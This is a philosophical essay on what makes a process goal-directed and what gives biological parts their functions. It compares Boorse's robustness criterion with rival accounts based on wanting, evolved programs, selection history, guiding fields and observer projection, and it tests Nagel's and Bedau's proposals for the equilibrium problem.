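The word "required" serves the same purpose as Sommerhoff's "only if". In the room that the neighbours keep at 20 °C, the heater doesn't need to change for the room to stay at 20 °C, so the heater's changes are not directed to that temperature. But Boorse's condition can hold even when the process fails to reach its goal. A cat may make exactly the leap required to catch a bird and still fail because another cat gets there first.

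Without the coenetic variable, Boorse's definition doesn't explain how a response comes to match its circumstance. It still excludes lucky matches, because luck would not have produced the right response in other conditions. Taken literally, "environmental" variation is too narrow, since it excludes damage to the system itself, such as a dung beetle losing its legs. Leaving out independence matters more, because without it the definition doesn't exclude the marble in a bowl.

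### Missing mice and competing goals

Boorse revised the definition to meet two objections from Israel Scheffler. A cat waiting at an empty mousehole may be after a mouse, but no behaviour is required for catching a mouse that doesn't exist. Boorse answered that the behaviour need only be appropriate, meaning the kind that catches mice when they are there. This also helps with a rat that has two open passages to its food, since taking either one is appropriate even though the rat could have used the other.

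Grim replied that waiting at *empty* mouseholes never catches mice, because a hole with a mouse in it isn't empty. That objection depends on how we describe the behaviour. The cat would do the same thing at an occupied hole, where it would often work. Grim's other example, a demented cat that does useless things in order to catch mice, is harder to answer. Boorse would have to either call those useless things appropriate or deny that the cat has the goal.

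Scheffler had also pointed out that the same behaviour may suit several goals. Boorse suggested that the true goal is the one whose pursuit is standardly guided by the internal mechanism behind the behaviour. Grim imagined a cat that does everything, including hunting, in as sinister a manner as possible. When it crouches by a mousehole merely to look sinister, the mechanism behind its behaviour also guides its hunting, so Boorse's test fails to identify the goal. Nagel had objected to explaining goals by genetic programs because nobody identifies goals by reading those programs. A similar objection applies to Boorse's revision, since an observer usually can't see the internal mechanism.

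Grim's last objection was that someone may take an easy means to an end but give up if the only alternative is strenuous. This shows that people may adapt their behavior to reach a goal under only a narrow range of conditions, but it rarely shows that there is no such range. Someone who wouldn't fetch a ladder to get a book would still have reached a little further along the shelf for it.

### The heart, from goal to malfunction

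Suppose a woman's heart pumps 5 litres of blood a minute while she sits and 15 litres while she runs upstairs. It would have pumped less if she had walked up. Her breathing and blood vessels also adjust, and together these changes keep her tissues supplied with oxygen. By the counterfactual test, keeping them supplied is a goal of her body.

The heart has a function because its pumping contributes to this goal and, through it, to her survival. A part need not adjust to anything itself to have a function. A stag's antlers can have a function without having a goal, as long as they contribute to the goals of the stag, which does adjust.

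The contribution also does not have to be indispensable. Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, quotes Boorse's remark that a heart helps to cause circulation even if a heart-lung machine is ready to take over. Boorse therefore avoids a difficulty in Nagel's argument about gills, which depended on the premise that fish could not respire without them.

*Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse 1977) defines a "normal function" as a statistically typical contribution to individual survival and reproduction among members of a reference class, usually an age group of one sex of a species. Hearts typically make that contribution by pumping, not by making sounds. If a doctor hears an odd murmur and saves the patient's life, the sound has performed a function only in Boorse's weakest sense, as a soldier's pocket Bible does if it happens to stop a bullet. Similarly,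 if a squirrel escapes a car because its tail catches in a crack, protection from cars doesn't become a normal function of squirrels' tails.

On this account, an organism is healthy when every part is ready to perform its normal functions on typical occasions with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below that level. Suppose that women of this age can typically raise the flow to at least 12 litres a minute. A heart that manages 5 litres at rest but never more than 7 is diseased, even if the woman never exerts herself enough to need more. Boorse admits that the exact cut-off is conventional, though he thinks most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard.

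A heart that has stopped contributes nothing to the organism's goals, so it seems to have no function that it could fail to perform. Boorse accepted this in *A Rebuttal on Functions* (2002). According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Functions*, the volume in which the rebuttal appeared, he distinguished the normal function of a type of organ from the actual function of a single organ. The stopped heart is still a heart, because anatomists classify organs by structure, but it lacks the function that hearts normally have. The reviewer suggests that many will see it as a defect of the account if no heart can malfunction. Boorse can still call the heart diseased, so part of the dispute is about words. But his norm is only a description of what is typical, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that a heart *ought* to pump.

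### Choosing among an organism's goals

Boorse describes an organism as a hierarchy of goals. Cells are directed to making certain compounds, which contribute to muscle contraction. Contraction contributes to behaviour such as building a nest or catching prey, which contributes to survival and reproduction. Not every goal is a steady state, since growth, movement and reproduction upset an equilibrium. A part's function is its contribution to the goals at the top, so the kidney's function is to remove wastes, not to keep the bladder full.

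The hierarchy helps with systems that are directed to the wrong state. Bourgeois describes a case from Melander in which kidneys start to keep the blood's water content at a level that would kill the animal. Their behaviour alone would make that level their goal, just as 25 °C is the goal state of a thermostat with a bent dial. Boorse can call the kidneys defective because they no longer serve survival, but only if he has already fixed survival as a higher goal.

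Determining an organism's top goals is difficult because the definition assigns it many goals. Boorse points out that, on Sommerhoff's analysis, an organism directed to G is also directed to anything that G causes throughout the relevant range of conditions, because behaviour that adjusts to secure G also secures those effects. Nagel had wanted to exclude accidental accompaniments of a goal, such as the constant height of the mercury in a heated room, but Boorse accepts the additional goals. An animal's behaviour may contribute at once to its own survival, its reproduction, the survival of its species and genes, and the equilibrium of its ecosystem.

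Boorse concluded that the highest goals are partly indeterminate and that a biologist's interests must settle them. Geneticists and ecologists may choose differently. For physiology he chose individual survival and reproduction, based on physiology texts. Whether a trait contributes to the chosen goal is then an empirical question. But whatever keeps a heart pumping also keeps it making sounds, and the counterfactual test doesn't favour one of two outcomes that a system reaches equally reliably. The choice of goal excludes the sounds, because physiologists care about survival and reproduction.

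In 2002, Boorse relied less on interests. Following Sommerhoff, he argued that life is a kind of natural goal-directedness, so it is "not arbitrary" to put survival and reproduction at the top. The goals just below them are then matters of fact, which the test can establish. This is a better argument for survival than for reproduction. A Pacific salmon dies soon after spawning, so reproducing doesn't continue its own life. If its life is said to continue in its offspring, the goal seems to belong to the lineage and not to the individual fish.

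### Boorse's other replies in 2002

Boorse returned to the problem of the missing mouse and suggested that an internal representation of the goal state might solve it. Bourgeois objects that this contradicts the cybernetic principle that goals consist in observable behaviour, and he doubts that anything in a plant could represent a goal state. Boorse does concede with this suggestion that behaviour may not be enough. He needed it less for the cat, whose waiting he could already call appropriate, than for someone searching for a thing that has never existed.

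Another worry was that the theory treats artefacts and organisms differently. A thermostat adjusts by itself, but a chair has a function only because someone intends to sit on it. Boorse did not think this made the theory disunified, because in both cases a function is a contribution to a goal, and he saw no reason why all goals must be determined in the same way.

Critics also complained that Boorse's account assigns functions too easily. Lowell Nissen asked whether a bush has a function when a rabbit hides in it. Boorse agreed that it does if the bush regularly helps, and that rain has a function in the lives of plants. He added that such functions don't explain why the rain exists. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews infers that a fly performs a function if someone chases it into the next room just before a truck crashes into the room they left. The reviewer doubts that "function"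 then means more than "cause". It does mean a little more, because it implies that the effect helped a system towards something for which the system would have adjusted its behaviour. But it doesn't explain why the fly was there, and Wright wanted functions to explain that kind of fact.

Sperm raised the opposite problem, since hardly any contribute to reproduction. Boorse replied that fertilising an egg is the only function a sperm ever performs, so that must be its normal function if it has one. Bourgeois finds this imprecise, because the typical sperm never has the chance to fertilise one.

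### Piccinini: a list of goals without the test

Gualtiero Piccinini and his co-authors keep Boorse's view of functions but change its basis. In *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations*, Garson and Piccinini (2014) present their theory as an improved version of Boorse's and define functions as non-negligible contributions to survival or inclusive fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. In *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, Maley and Piccinini call survival and inclusive fitness the paradigmatic "objective goals" of organisms. In *Functional Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2020) lists four biological goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping, and counts any other goals that organisms pursue as nonbiological.

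*Rethinking Biological Functions* drops Boorse's counterfactual test. In it, Dong and Piccinini say that belonging to a goal-directed system seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a trait to have functions. They justify their list of goals by saying that populations must pursue these goals to continue existing, and that organisms spend energy on them. But a candle flame also needs fuel to continue and spends energy while it burns, and nobody thinks it pursues fuel. An account of goals has to distinguish pursuing a condition from merely depending on it, which Boorse's test was meant to do. The list avoids his problem with multiplying goals, but it doesn't explain what makes its entries goals.

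Dong and Piccinini still use a different counterfactual in *Rethinking Functions*. They consider a pneumonia pandemic that leaves most lungs unable to oxygenate the blood, and argue that the lungs keep their function because, if they did contribute to survival, they would do so by oxygenating blood. Similarly, a given sperm has a tiny chance of fertilising an egg, but if it contributes to reproduction at all, the chance that it does so by fertilising an egg is close to one. These conditionals concern how a trait contributes when it does contribute, and they don't require anything to adjust when conditions change.

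Fabian Hundertmark objects that if a trait can have a function that no actual instance of it performs, wombs might have the function of releasing eggs, since doing so would be useful. Dong and Piccinini's wording suggests the answer that wombs that contribute to reproduction don't do so by releasing eggs. But this answer relies on wombs that work properly, and is harder to give if none are left.

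Adjustment may still help Piccinini with a problem that he discusses in *Teleological Functions* (2021) and credits to Elselijn Kingma. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because poison has paralysed it. It contributes equally little in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini answers that the runner's body is making a trade-off, diverting blood from the stomach to the muscles because running is more urgent. Boorse's test can help identify this trade-off. If the runner stopped, blood would return to the stomach and digestion would resume, whereas the poisoned stomach would stay still whether its owner ran or rested.

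Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, keeps the test that Piccinini drops. He uses the term "homestates" for the states that organisms adjust to reach, and he allows one animal to have homestates that conflict, such as safety and a full stomach for an antelope. He avoids the word "goal" because he doesn't think such states are teleological by themselves. In his view, a heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts helped the animal's ancestors reach their homestates, and that success partly explains why this heart exists.

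## Rival views: an inner aim, a history of selection, a surrounding field, or the observer

Capraru uses a counterfactual test to find an animal's homestates and brings in history only to explain functions. Other writers think the goal itself depends on something the test leaves out, variously a state inside the system, a past in which the behaviour was beneficial, a larger structure around the system, or the mind of the observer.

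### Wanting, and states like it

Suppose a woman has left her keys at the office and is looking for them at home. She checks her coat, a kitchen drawer and the car, then gives up after ten minutes. Her search never brought her nearer to the keys, but we have no doubt what she was looking for. She wanted her keys and thought they might be in one of those places.

Woodfield (1976) based a general account of goals on wanting. As Nissen (1984) presents it in *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, someone acts for a goal because they believe that the action contributes to the goal and is good, where "good" means "desired". So when a woman searches a drawer for her keys, her goal is to find them because that is what she wants. Her search may also leave the drawer tidier, but that isn't her goal because she wasn't searching for that reason. Her desire is the same whether the keys are in her coat or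 at the bottom of a river. People can even want to find something that doesn't exist, such as the nonexistent chemical element that scientists look for in Tugby's example in *Teleology*.

Nissen objected that people don't desire all their goals. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) describe a possible case. Someone sets out to clear pine cones from a yard, stops for a snack, stops again to answer a text message and eventually goes outside. They don't want to clear the pine cones and only feel that they should. McShea and Babcock treat the person's intention as the outcome of several competing wants, and Woodfield could say the same. But "wanting" would then mean little more than having the goal.

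A defender of the robustness criterion can accept that desire explains the woman's search. The desire also affects what she would have done in other conditions. If she had seen her keys in the drawer and carried on searching, we would doubt that she was looking for them. In people, the desire plausibly comes first and the counterfactuals follow from it. This is much less plausible for tadpoles, as Nagel complained, and Woodfield's view needs tadpoles to have some state that resembles wanting in more than its results.

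### Mayr's evolved program

Mayr's inner factor, an evolved program, doesn't have to resemble anything mental. He called the processes that such a program guides "teleonomic". Okasha's list of them includes the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, a bacterium's movement towards oxygen and a salmon's return to its stream. Mayr did not count a red-hot iron bar's cooling to room temperature as teleonomic, because the bar reaches that end point through the laws of nature alone.

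Mayr thought that negative feedback makes such processes more precise but isn't essential to them, and that the mechanism that starts them matters more. He had found a real gap in the feedback account, which can explain how a migrating swallow gets back on course after the wind blows it off, but not why it set off south in the autumn. The program existed before the journey, so the explanation doesn't depend on the future. It doesn't depend on a mind either. *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993) reproduces a passage in which Mayr wrote that action based on an animal's genetic code is exactly as purposive as the output of a suitably programmed computer, and called this "a purely mechanistic purposiveness".

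The weak point is the idea that DNA contains such a program, which Okasha considers a metaphor at best. Genes play a crucial part in all the processes Mayr had in mind, but cells use them differently in different surroundings. In many turtles, for instance, nest temperature determines an embryo's sex. Mayr's open programs leave room for learning, but he still expected the program to start the process, though often a signal from outside switches on the relevant genes.

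The biologist Michael Levin's work on flatworms raises a further problem. Babcock and McShea describe the work in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (2023). If an experimenter cuts off a worm's head and tail and alters the electrical state of the rest of its body, the worm can grow a head at each end. If the experimenter later cuts off both heads, the worm grows two again, and it keeps doing so after repeated cuts, although its genes have not changed.

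If the worm's genes fix its goal, the worm is aiming for one head and fails each time it regenerates. By the robustness criterion, its goal is now two heads, because it would restore them after further cuts. The criterion is more useful to an experimenter for predicting what the worm will do next. Mayr could count the electrical state as part of the program, but evolution did not produce that part, and we would have discovered it by watching what the worm regrows.

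### An inner representation of the goal

Okasha suggests keeping Mayr's idea that the goal has a counterpart inside the system, but replacing the program with a representation. A system might represent the goal internally, compare it with its actual state and change that state to match. The representation need not be conscious. Cognitive scientists already explain much behaviour by representations that the person or animal is unaware of, so Okasha thinks the notion of a representation is in better standing than the notion of a genetic program. His proposal also explains why the woman's search belongs with simpler cases, since a conscious aim is one kind of representation. Mayr called both conscious and programmed behaviour goal-directed but couldn't easily say what they had in common.

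Tugby describes an earlier proposal by the philosopher Frederick Adams, in which the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature. The essay *Folk-Psychological Explanations* uses a thermostat to illustrate how beliefs and desires lead to action. The thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will warm it, and closes the switch. According to the essay, a vending machine does not illustrate the same pattern, even if its inner state determines whether a Coke costs a dime or a nickel, so an inner state that affects the output is not enough. According to Tugby, Woodfield thought that talk of representation in such simple machines might be only a metaphor.

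The thermostat with the bent dial is a good test of Adams's view. The dial reads 20 °C, but the system holds the room at 25 °C. If the number on the dial represents the goal, the goal is 20 °C and the system never reaches it. But the number gets its meaning from the people who printed it, and Adams requires a representation that belongs to the machine itself. Inside the machine, the dial's position only sets the temperature at which a switch opens, which is 25 °C. If this causal role makes the position a representation, we find out what it represents by using the robustness test again and finding the temperature the system would maintain in different weather.

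Okasha doesn't claim that representation covers every case. For it to cover a tadpole, the tadpole's genes would presumably have to represent a frog, which is more controversial than representation in a nervous system. Behaviour can also look more planned than it is. He cites the psychologist Louise Barrett's example of *Portia* spiders, which look around before going round an obstacle to reach their prey, and keep going when the prey is out of sight. Experiments showed that a spider decides which way to turn from moment to moment by a simple rule, based on whether it can see horizontal lines. The spider may still represent its prey in some way, but it doesn't need to represent the detour.

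A defender of the criterion can therefore treat representations as one explanation of robust behaviour. A woman's image of her keys, a stored temperature and a spider's rule may each help produce it, but none is required for a system to have a goal.

### Wright: behaviour that occurs because of what it tends to do

Larry Wright held that a behaviour B is for the sake of a goal G if:

- B tends to bring about G;
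- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

He analysed functions in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), he thought that a thing's function is Z if it is there because it does Z, and if Z results from its being there.

A rat presses a lever because pressing tends to produce food. If pressing had never produced any, the rat would have stopped. A marble's rolling also tends to bring it to the bottom of a bowl, but the marble doesn't roll because rolling takes it there. It would roll just as readily down a slope that led off the edge of a table.

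Wright's definition has an advantage over the robustness criterion because it makes the goal part of the explanation of the behaviour. It also seems to avoid backward causation, since a tendency to produce food can exist before any food arrives. Past results usually connect the tendency to the behaviour. The rat's earlier presses produced food, and in evolution the ancestors whose behaviour had useful results left more offspring. Later philosophers based theories of biological function on natural selection, and these have much in common with Wright's account.

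Nissen denied that Wright's definition fits deliberate human action, the case where it seemed safest. A woman searches her coat because she *believes* that searching it may turn up her keys, and she would search it even if doing so had no tendency to turn them up. Wright thought that we describe animals and machines as having goals by extending, through metaphor, the way we describe people. If human action lacks the structure that Wright described, the metaphor can't carry that structure over to animals.

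Wright needed reference to purpose to drop out when people extend the language in this way, but Nissen denied that it does. He also argued that Wright had not removed the threat of backward causation for non-human behaviour. He thought the definition failed for behaviour that is directed towards an impossible goal but isn't required for it. An inventor polishing the wheels of a perpetual-motion machine seems to be an example, because polishing them has no tendency to produce perpetual motion.

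The objection about backward causation is least convincing against theories that connect behaviour to its goal through past events. When a rat presses a lever because earlier presses produced food, all the causes come before the effect. But a defender of the robustness criterion can ask about systems with no relevant past. Suppose a storm throws together some scrap metal that happens to work as a thermostat and heater. From its first minute, it would hold a room at one temperature in changing weather. It would have a goal immediately under the robustness criterion, but under a historical theory it would have none until its behaviour had a history.

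History can also point to the wrong goal. If a weapon homes in on targets that its designers never intended, it would be dangerous to infer its goal from their reasons for building it. Wright's own plankton example raises a similar problem. He wrote that experiments with lamps could establish the plankton's goal, which he took to be constant light. But if Okasha is right that the benefit is escape from predators, selection points to safety as the goal. Wright could say that the plankton rise at a given moment because rising tends to restore the light. That is true, but this explanation describes how they respond now and doesn't depend on their ancestors.

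Boorse and others criticised Wright's analysis of functions for being too broad. Suppose a bolt has rusted so firmly that nobody can take it out to clean it. The rust is still there because it holds the bolt, and it holds the bolt because it is there, so on Wright's analysis its function is to hold the bolt. The robustness criterion doesn't count this as a goal, since nothing in the rust would change to keep the bolt in place if someone used a better spanner.

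### A larger structure that guides from outside

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock look for the source of direction in a thing's surroundings instead of its history. In their field theory, persistence and plasticity are signs of goal-directedness but don't define it. A thing is goal-directed because a larger physical structure, a "field", surrounds and guides it. The field could be a chemical gradient, the Earth's magnetism or even an advertising campaign, as long as it can affect the thing almost wherever the thing goes.

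One example in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) is a bacterium in water through which food is spreading. It can't head straight for the food. It swims in a straight run, tumbles until it faces a random new direction, and runs again. Its internal machinery detects whether the food concentration is rising and, if so, makes the run longer.

Suppose, to simplify, that the bacterium moves along a line at 20 micrometres per second and that half its runs go up the gradient. If we ignore the time it spends tumbling, its average speed towards the food is:

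average speed = 20 × (U − D) ÷ (U + D)

Here U and D are the durations, in seconds, of a run up the gradient and a run down it. With U = 2 and D = 1, the average is about 6.7 micrometres per second, and the bacterium climbs a millimetre in two and a half minutes. If the concentration is the same everywhere, U equals D and the average is zero.

The bacterium can start anywhere in the gradient, so its behaviour is plastic. If a grain of sand sends it 100 micrometres the wrong way, it makes up the distance in about 15 seconds on average, so its behaviour is also persistent. Babcock and McShea argue that the bacterium's insides can't account for this on their own, because they contain no information about where the food is. That information is in the gradient. They add that a field such as the gradient directs behaviour without fully controlling it. Sand, a current or the bacterium's own tumbles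 can take it away from the food, so it can fail to get there.

Experiments on dung beetles support this view. A beetle rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, before another beetle can steal it. Some species steer by polarised sunlight and others, at night, by the Milky Way. When Marie Dacke and her colleagues put small shields on beetles' heads to hide the sky, the beetles lost their way. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea argue that purely internal guidance would be fragile. One bump could ruin a stored sequence of leg movements, and a stored map would mislead the beetle wherever the ground differed from it. The beetle can recover from almost any mistake when its guide, like the sky, is present everywhere.

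The guiding field can also be inside an organism, as long as it is outside the part it guides. In a young fruit-fly embryo, cells secrete molecules that form gradients across the whole body and help determine where the head and limbs will grow. In people, Babcock and McShea suggest, wants are large patterns of brain activity that guide smaller centres controlling movement. They compare a swimmer carried out to sea by a rip current with one who swims out to escape noisy children. They consider both swimmers goal-directed, but only the second an agent, because her own wants direct her.

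A defender of the criterion can accept most of this as an account of *how* some systems manage to be robust. In Sommerhoff's terms, the gradient lets the bacterium's response match its circumstances. But the gradient doesn't determine what the goal is. Oxygen attracts some kinds of bacteria and repels others. In the same gradient, a cell that lengthens its runs when oxygen rises will climb, and one that lengthens them when oxygen falls will descend. Two beetles can also leave the same pile in opposite directions under the same sky. Babcock and McShea accept that to know whether a given thing in a field will behave in a goal-directed way, we need to know its internal mechanisms as well as the field's properties. For the bacteria, those mechanisms also determine which end of the gradient is the goal.

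A beetle wearing a shield has lost its field, so the theory implies that nothing is directing it away from the pile. Yet it seems natural to say that it is still trying to leave. The criterion allows this, because the shield has only taken the beetle outside its range of conditions, and it would walk straight if it could see the sky. The criterion also classifies the rip current more sensibly. The current may carry the swimmer out whatever she does, but neither adjusts to keep her on that course.

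Critics complain that field theory finds goals in too many places. García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that the theory ignores the difference between processes that run down, such as cooling, and those that use such tendencies to keep a system away from equilibrium, as living things do. Babcock and McShea accept that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed, though only minimally. They consider a beetle more goal-directed because it contains many levels of fields, each guiding smaller parts. They also reply that "field" is no more permissive a concept than "mechanism", which philosophers of science readily use.

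### Goals as something we project

Okasha takes seriously the possibility that the processes people call goal-directed have nothing in common except their effect on us. He gives three reasons to doubt that they form a natural kind, a class whose members share a nature that science can investigate. First, biologists constantly mention functions but seldom goals, although neuroscientists and psychologists do use the term. Second, the supposed class is very mixed, since it includes wound healing, migration, writing an article and the running of an engine. A biologist who finds out how a tadpole becomes a frog learns nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. Third, psychological studies suggest that from an early age people see purposes where there are none, a bias that scientists and philosophers may share.

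Goal-directed processes might therefore form a single class because of how we react to them. A firefly's mating display looks as if the firefly were consciously pursuing a goal, and an immune system's production of T cells looks as if someone had designed it with a goal in mind. Woodfield's view requires that the causes of such processes really resemble human wanting, but this explanation requires only that the processes strike us in the same way. Someone who accepts it could drop talk of goals from biology as an anthropomorphic error, or keep it as a useful way to think about organisms.

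Okasha doesn't present this as established. He thinks the alternative is to find a common inner factor, most likely a representation. In his view, no definition based on behaviour has excluded the marble in a bowl, singled out one goal and allowed for failure together. He adds that such definitions fit people badly, because people often pursue an aim for a while and then change it or give up.

His point about mixed mechanisms is a good reason to doubt that goal-directedness is a natural kind, but it doesn't follow that we project it. Arsenic, snake venom and carbon monoxide kill in different ways, and someone who understands one may know little about the others, but they are poisonous however they strike anyone. Similarly, when the weather turns cold, a room with a thermostat stays at 20 °C and one with a constant heater does not, even if nobody is watching. The evidence of bias is a reason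 to test something under changed conditions before deciding that it has a goal. Experiments showed that people were wrong to think *Portia* spiders planned their routes, but the spiders do get round obstacles to their prey.

Choosing which outcome to call the goal is harder to do without an observer. The same adjustments can make several outcomes robust at once, and in 1976 Boorse relied on biologists' interests to choose among them. A defender of the cybernetic account can accept this and still hold that the robustness itself does not depend on the observer.

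### Four cases compared

None of these writers classified all four of the cases below, so some entries are inferences from their definitions.

| Case | Inner aim | History | Field | Observer | Robustness criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, if its setting represents a temperature | Yes, because people installed it for what it tends to do | Yes, slightly, with the surrounding air as guide | It strikes us as aiming at a temperature | Yes |
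| Developing tadpole | Yes for Mayr; otherwise only if something in it represents a frog | Yes, because the same steps produced frogs in earlier generations | Yes, through gradients among its cells | It strikes us as following a design | Yes |
| Knee reflex | Yes for Mayr, no if a goal needs a representation | Yes, if it evolved because it helps animals to stand | Probably not, since the tap is a brief local cause | Probably not, since a kick doesn't look like an attempt | Not the kick, though the system for standing may qualify |
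| Person who gives up | Yes, for as long as she wants it | Yes, if she acts because such acts tend to succeed | Yes, while her wants guide her | Yes, since she has a conscious aim | Yes, but over a limited range |

The rival views give different accounts of the knee reflex because it was selected for helping people stay standing, but a doctor tests it while the patient is sitting. If a history of selection determines the goal, the goal of the kick is to keep the patient upright.

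Giving up is less of a problem for the criterion than Okasha suggests. The woman would have found her keys if they had been in the coat, the drawer or the car, and she changed where she looked each time she failed. Her limited patience only limits the range of conditions in which she would have succeeded. But suppose her husband glances at the hall table, doesn't see his own keys and loses interest. By the criterion, his behaviour was barely plastic and not persistent at all, so he was hardly directed towards finding them. Most people would say that he was looking for his keys just as she was, only with less determination, and Woodfield can explain this by the fact that he wanted them.

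## Can the criterion tell a goal from a return to equilibrium?

Under the robustness criterion, a husband who glances at the hall table for his keys hardly qualifies as goal-directed, yet a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl seems to qualify. Bedau calls the task of excluding cases like the marble the equilibrium problem. This is difficult because some equilibrium systems do have goals, such as the one that keeps blood at about 90 per cent water. A solution must either exclude the marble while still counting those systems as goal-directed, or show that the marble is goal-directed too.

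### One equation for marbles and heaters

A marble near the bottom of a smooth bowl might obey this equation, in centimetres and seconds:

acceleration = −50 × displacement − 2 × velocity

The first term is the pull back towards the bottom and the second is friction. If someone releases the marble 4 cm to the right, it rolls back and forth, and after five seconds it stays within half a millimetre of the bottom. The same is true if it starts 2 cm to the left, so its behaviour is plastic. If a flick sends it from the bottom at 20 cm per second, it rolls about 2.3 cm away, turns back and settles again. That looks like persistence, because the force on the marble changes to oppose each displacement. A pendulum about 20 cm long, with similar friction, obeys the same equation when its swings are small.

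The resemblance to a controlled system can be exact. Suppose a heater gives 1,000 watts when a room is at 20 °C, and 400 watts more or less for each degree by which the room is too cold or too warm. When it is 10 °C outdoors, the room also loses an extra 100 watts for each degree above 20. With the 720,000 joules per degree that the heated room stored in the earlier example:

change in temperature per hour = −2.5 × (temperature − 20)

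The velocity of a marble sliding back downhill through thick syrup equals a negative constant times its displacement. A heater correcting an error follows an equation of the same form, so we can't tell from a record of the return which of the two produced it.

Nagel conceded that plasticity and persistence belong to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored", so he looked for a further condition.

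### Woodfield's objection and the Watt governor

He chose the condition of orthogonality, which requires that the variables involved be able to take any combination of values. The marble seems to fail this condition, because its position fixes the force on it. Woodfield objected that systems with real goals fail it too.

The steam engine that Nagel and Woodfield argued about shows why. A Watt governor has two weights on hinged arms that spin with the engine. If a heavier load slows the engine, the arms sink and open the steam valve wider, and the extra steam brings the speed back up. While the governor is working, each engine speed corresponds to one spread of the arms and one valve opening. The engine's speed therefore fixes the flow of steam, just as the marble's position fixes the force on it. If this means the marble has no goal, the engine should have none either.

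Nagel replied that the two cases differ in what produces the match. When the governor is not connected to the engine, he wrote, "any speed of the engine is compatible with any spread of the arms". The laws of nature permit every pairing of speed and spread, and only the connection between the parts rules most of them out. He added that if a law of nature tied the governor to the engine's speed, the engine would no longer count as goal-directed.

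This reply depends on a distinction between laws of nature and regularities that hold only in particular structures. Bedau reports that Nagel defended the distinction.

### Bedau's six conditions

Nagel did not say exactly which variables must be independent, so Bedau tried several readings of the requirement, along with one proposal from another source, and rejected them all.

| Condition on a system with a goal | Case against it |
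|---|---|
| 1. At least two independent variables govern it | Rubber and balloon pendulums meet it |
| 2. At least two independent restoring forces govern it | A magnetic pendulum meets it |
| 3. Its restoring variables are independent but coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail it |
| 4. The deflecting variables are independent of the restoring ones | Most systems with goals fail it |
| 5. They are independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about | A marble in a bowl meets it, since the balance is lost if the bowl shatters |
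| 6. The causal connection between them is not simple and direct | An elaborate pendulum meets it |

The rubber pendulum hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature. The balloon pendulum hangs from a balloon that drifts up and down, which slightly changes the pull of gravity on the bob. Temperature and air pressure vary independently of gravity, so each pendulum has two independent variables, but neither temperature nor air pressure helps bring the bob back. These counterexamples succeed. Condition 1 may not exclude even a simple pendulum, because a bob at any position could be moving at any velocity. The condition excludes a simple pendulum, as Bedau thinks it does, only if we leave velocity off the list of variables.

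Condition 2 excludes the rubber and balloon pendulums, since gravity alone restores them. But a steel bob swinging above a magnet meets the condition because it has two restoring forces, though it has no more of a goal than the other pendulums. The condition is also too strict, because it excludes a steam engine with a governor, which has only one restoring variable, the flow of steam.

The magnetic pendulum might fail to count as goal-directed because gravity and magnetism don't work together, which is the idea behind condition 3. Bedau replies that the kidneys and muscles don't either, because each responds only to the water content of the blood. This reply relies on Nagel's simplified physiology. In a real body, the brain detects that the blood is too concentrated, then makes the person thirsty and releases a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. But condition 3 is too strict anyway,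 because it excludes every system with only one means of correction, including the steam engine.

Condition 4 is the reading that Woodfield attacked, and his objection defeats it. Bedau's explanation of why the condition excludes pendulums is less convincing. He says the disturbing and restoring forces on a pendulum balance at every moment, but an unbalanced force acts on a bob swinging back after a gust. The condition excludes the bob simply because its displacement determines the restoring force.

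Condition 5 is Nagel's reply to Woodfield. As Bedau words it, the condition requires that the system bring about the balance because of the variables' role in goal-directed processes. Referring to goal-directed processes would make a definition of goals circular, so a defender should mention only the system's structure. Bedau objects that a bowl is also a structure. If someone shatters it or slices off its sides, matching restoring forces no longer counter disturbances, and the same is true when someone disconnects a governor.

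The parallel is imperfect because a disconnected governor still has arms, which can have any spread at any engine speed, whereas a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force to compare with the marble's position. A block on a spring avoids this problem. Suppose the block sits on a smooth table, hooked to a spring fixed to a wall, so that the spring pulls it back when it moves away from the wall. If the spring is unhooked, the block can be anywhere while the spring has any length. The laws of nature permit every pairing of position and length, and only the hook rules most of them out. The block therefore satisfies condition 5 in the same way as the steam engine, so the condition fails to tell a goal from a return to equilibrium.

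The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested condition 6. To refute it, Bedau imagines a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from the bob of another pendulum above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the rubber. Most of this complexity doesn't lengthen the path from displacement to restoring force, because moving the bob has no effect on the waterfall or the traffic. A better counterexample would connect the block to its spring through a hundred levers, since the path would then be long and indirect but the block would have no more of a goal than before.

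Bedau concludes that having a goal differs in kind from merely behaving as if one had it, and that no amount of extra complexity can give a system a goal. His examples, once repaired, show that adding variables, forces or levers is not enough, but they don't show that every condition on a system's organisation must fail, because none of the six concerns the direction of influence between the parts.

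### Does a varying response do better?

Sommerhoff's directive correlation requires a response that varies to fit the circumstances. This excludes a ball on a pinboard, but not a pendulum. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, pointed out that a pendulum moved to the right develops a force to the left, and vice versa. He wrote that in every stable system a variety of disturbances evokes "a variety of matched reactions". Only Sommerhoff's further requirement that mismatches be possible counts against the pendulum, and the block on a spring meets that requirement too. An earlier push determines both the block's position and the spring's length. In a mismatch, with the block to the right but the spring compressed as if after a push to the left, the spring would push the block further right.

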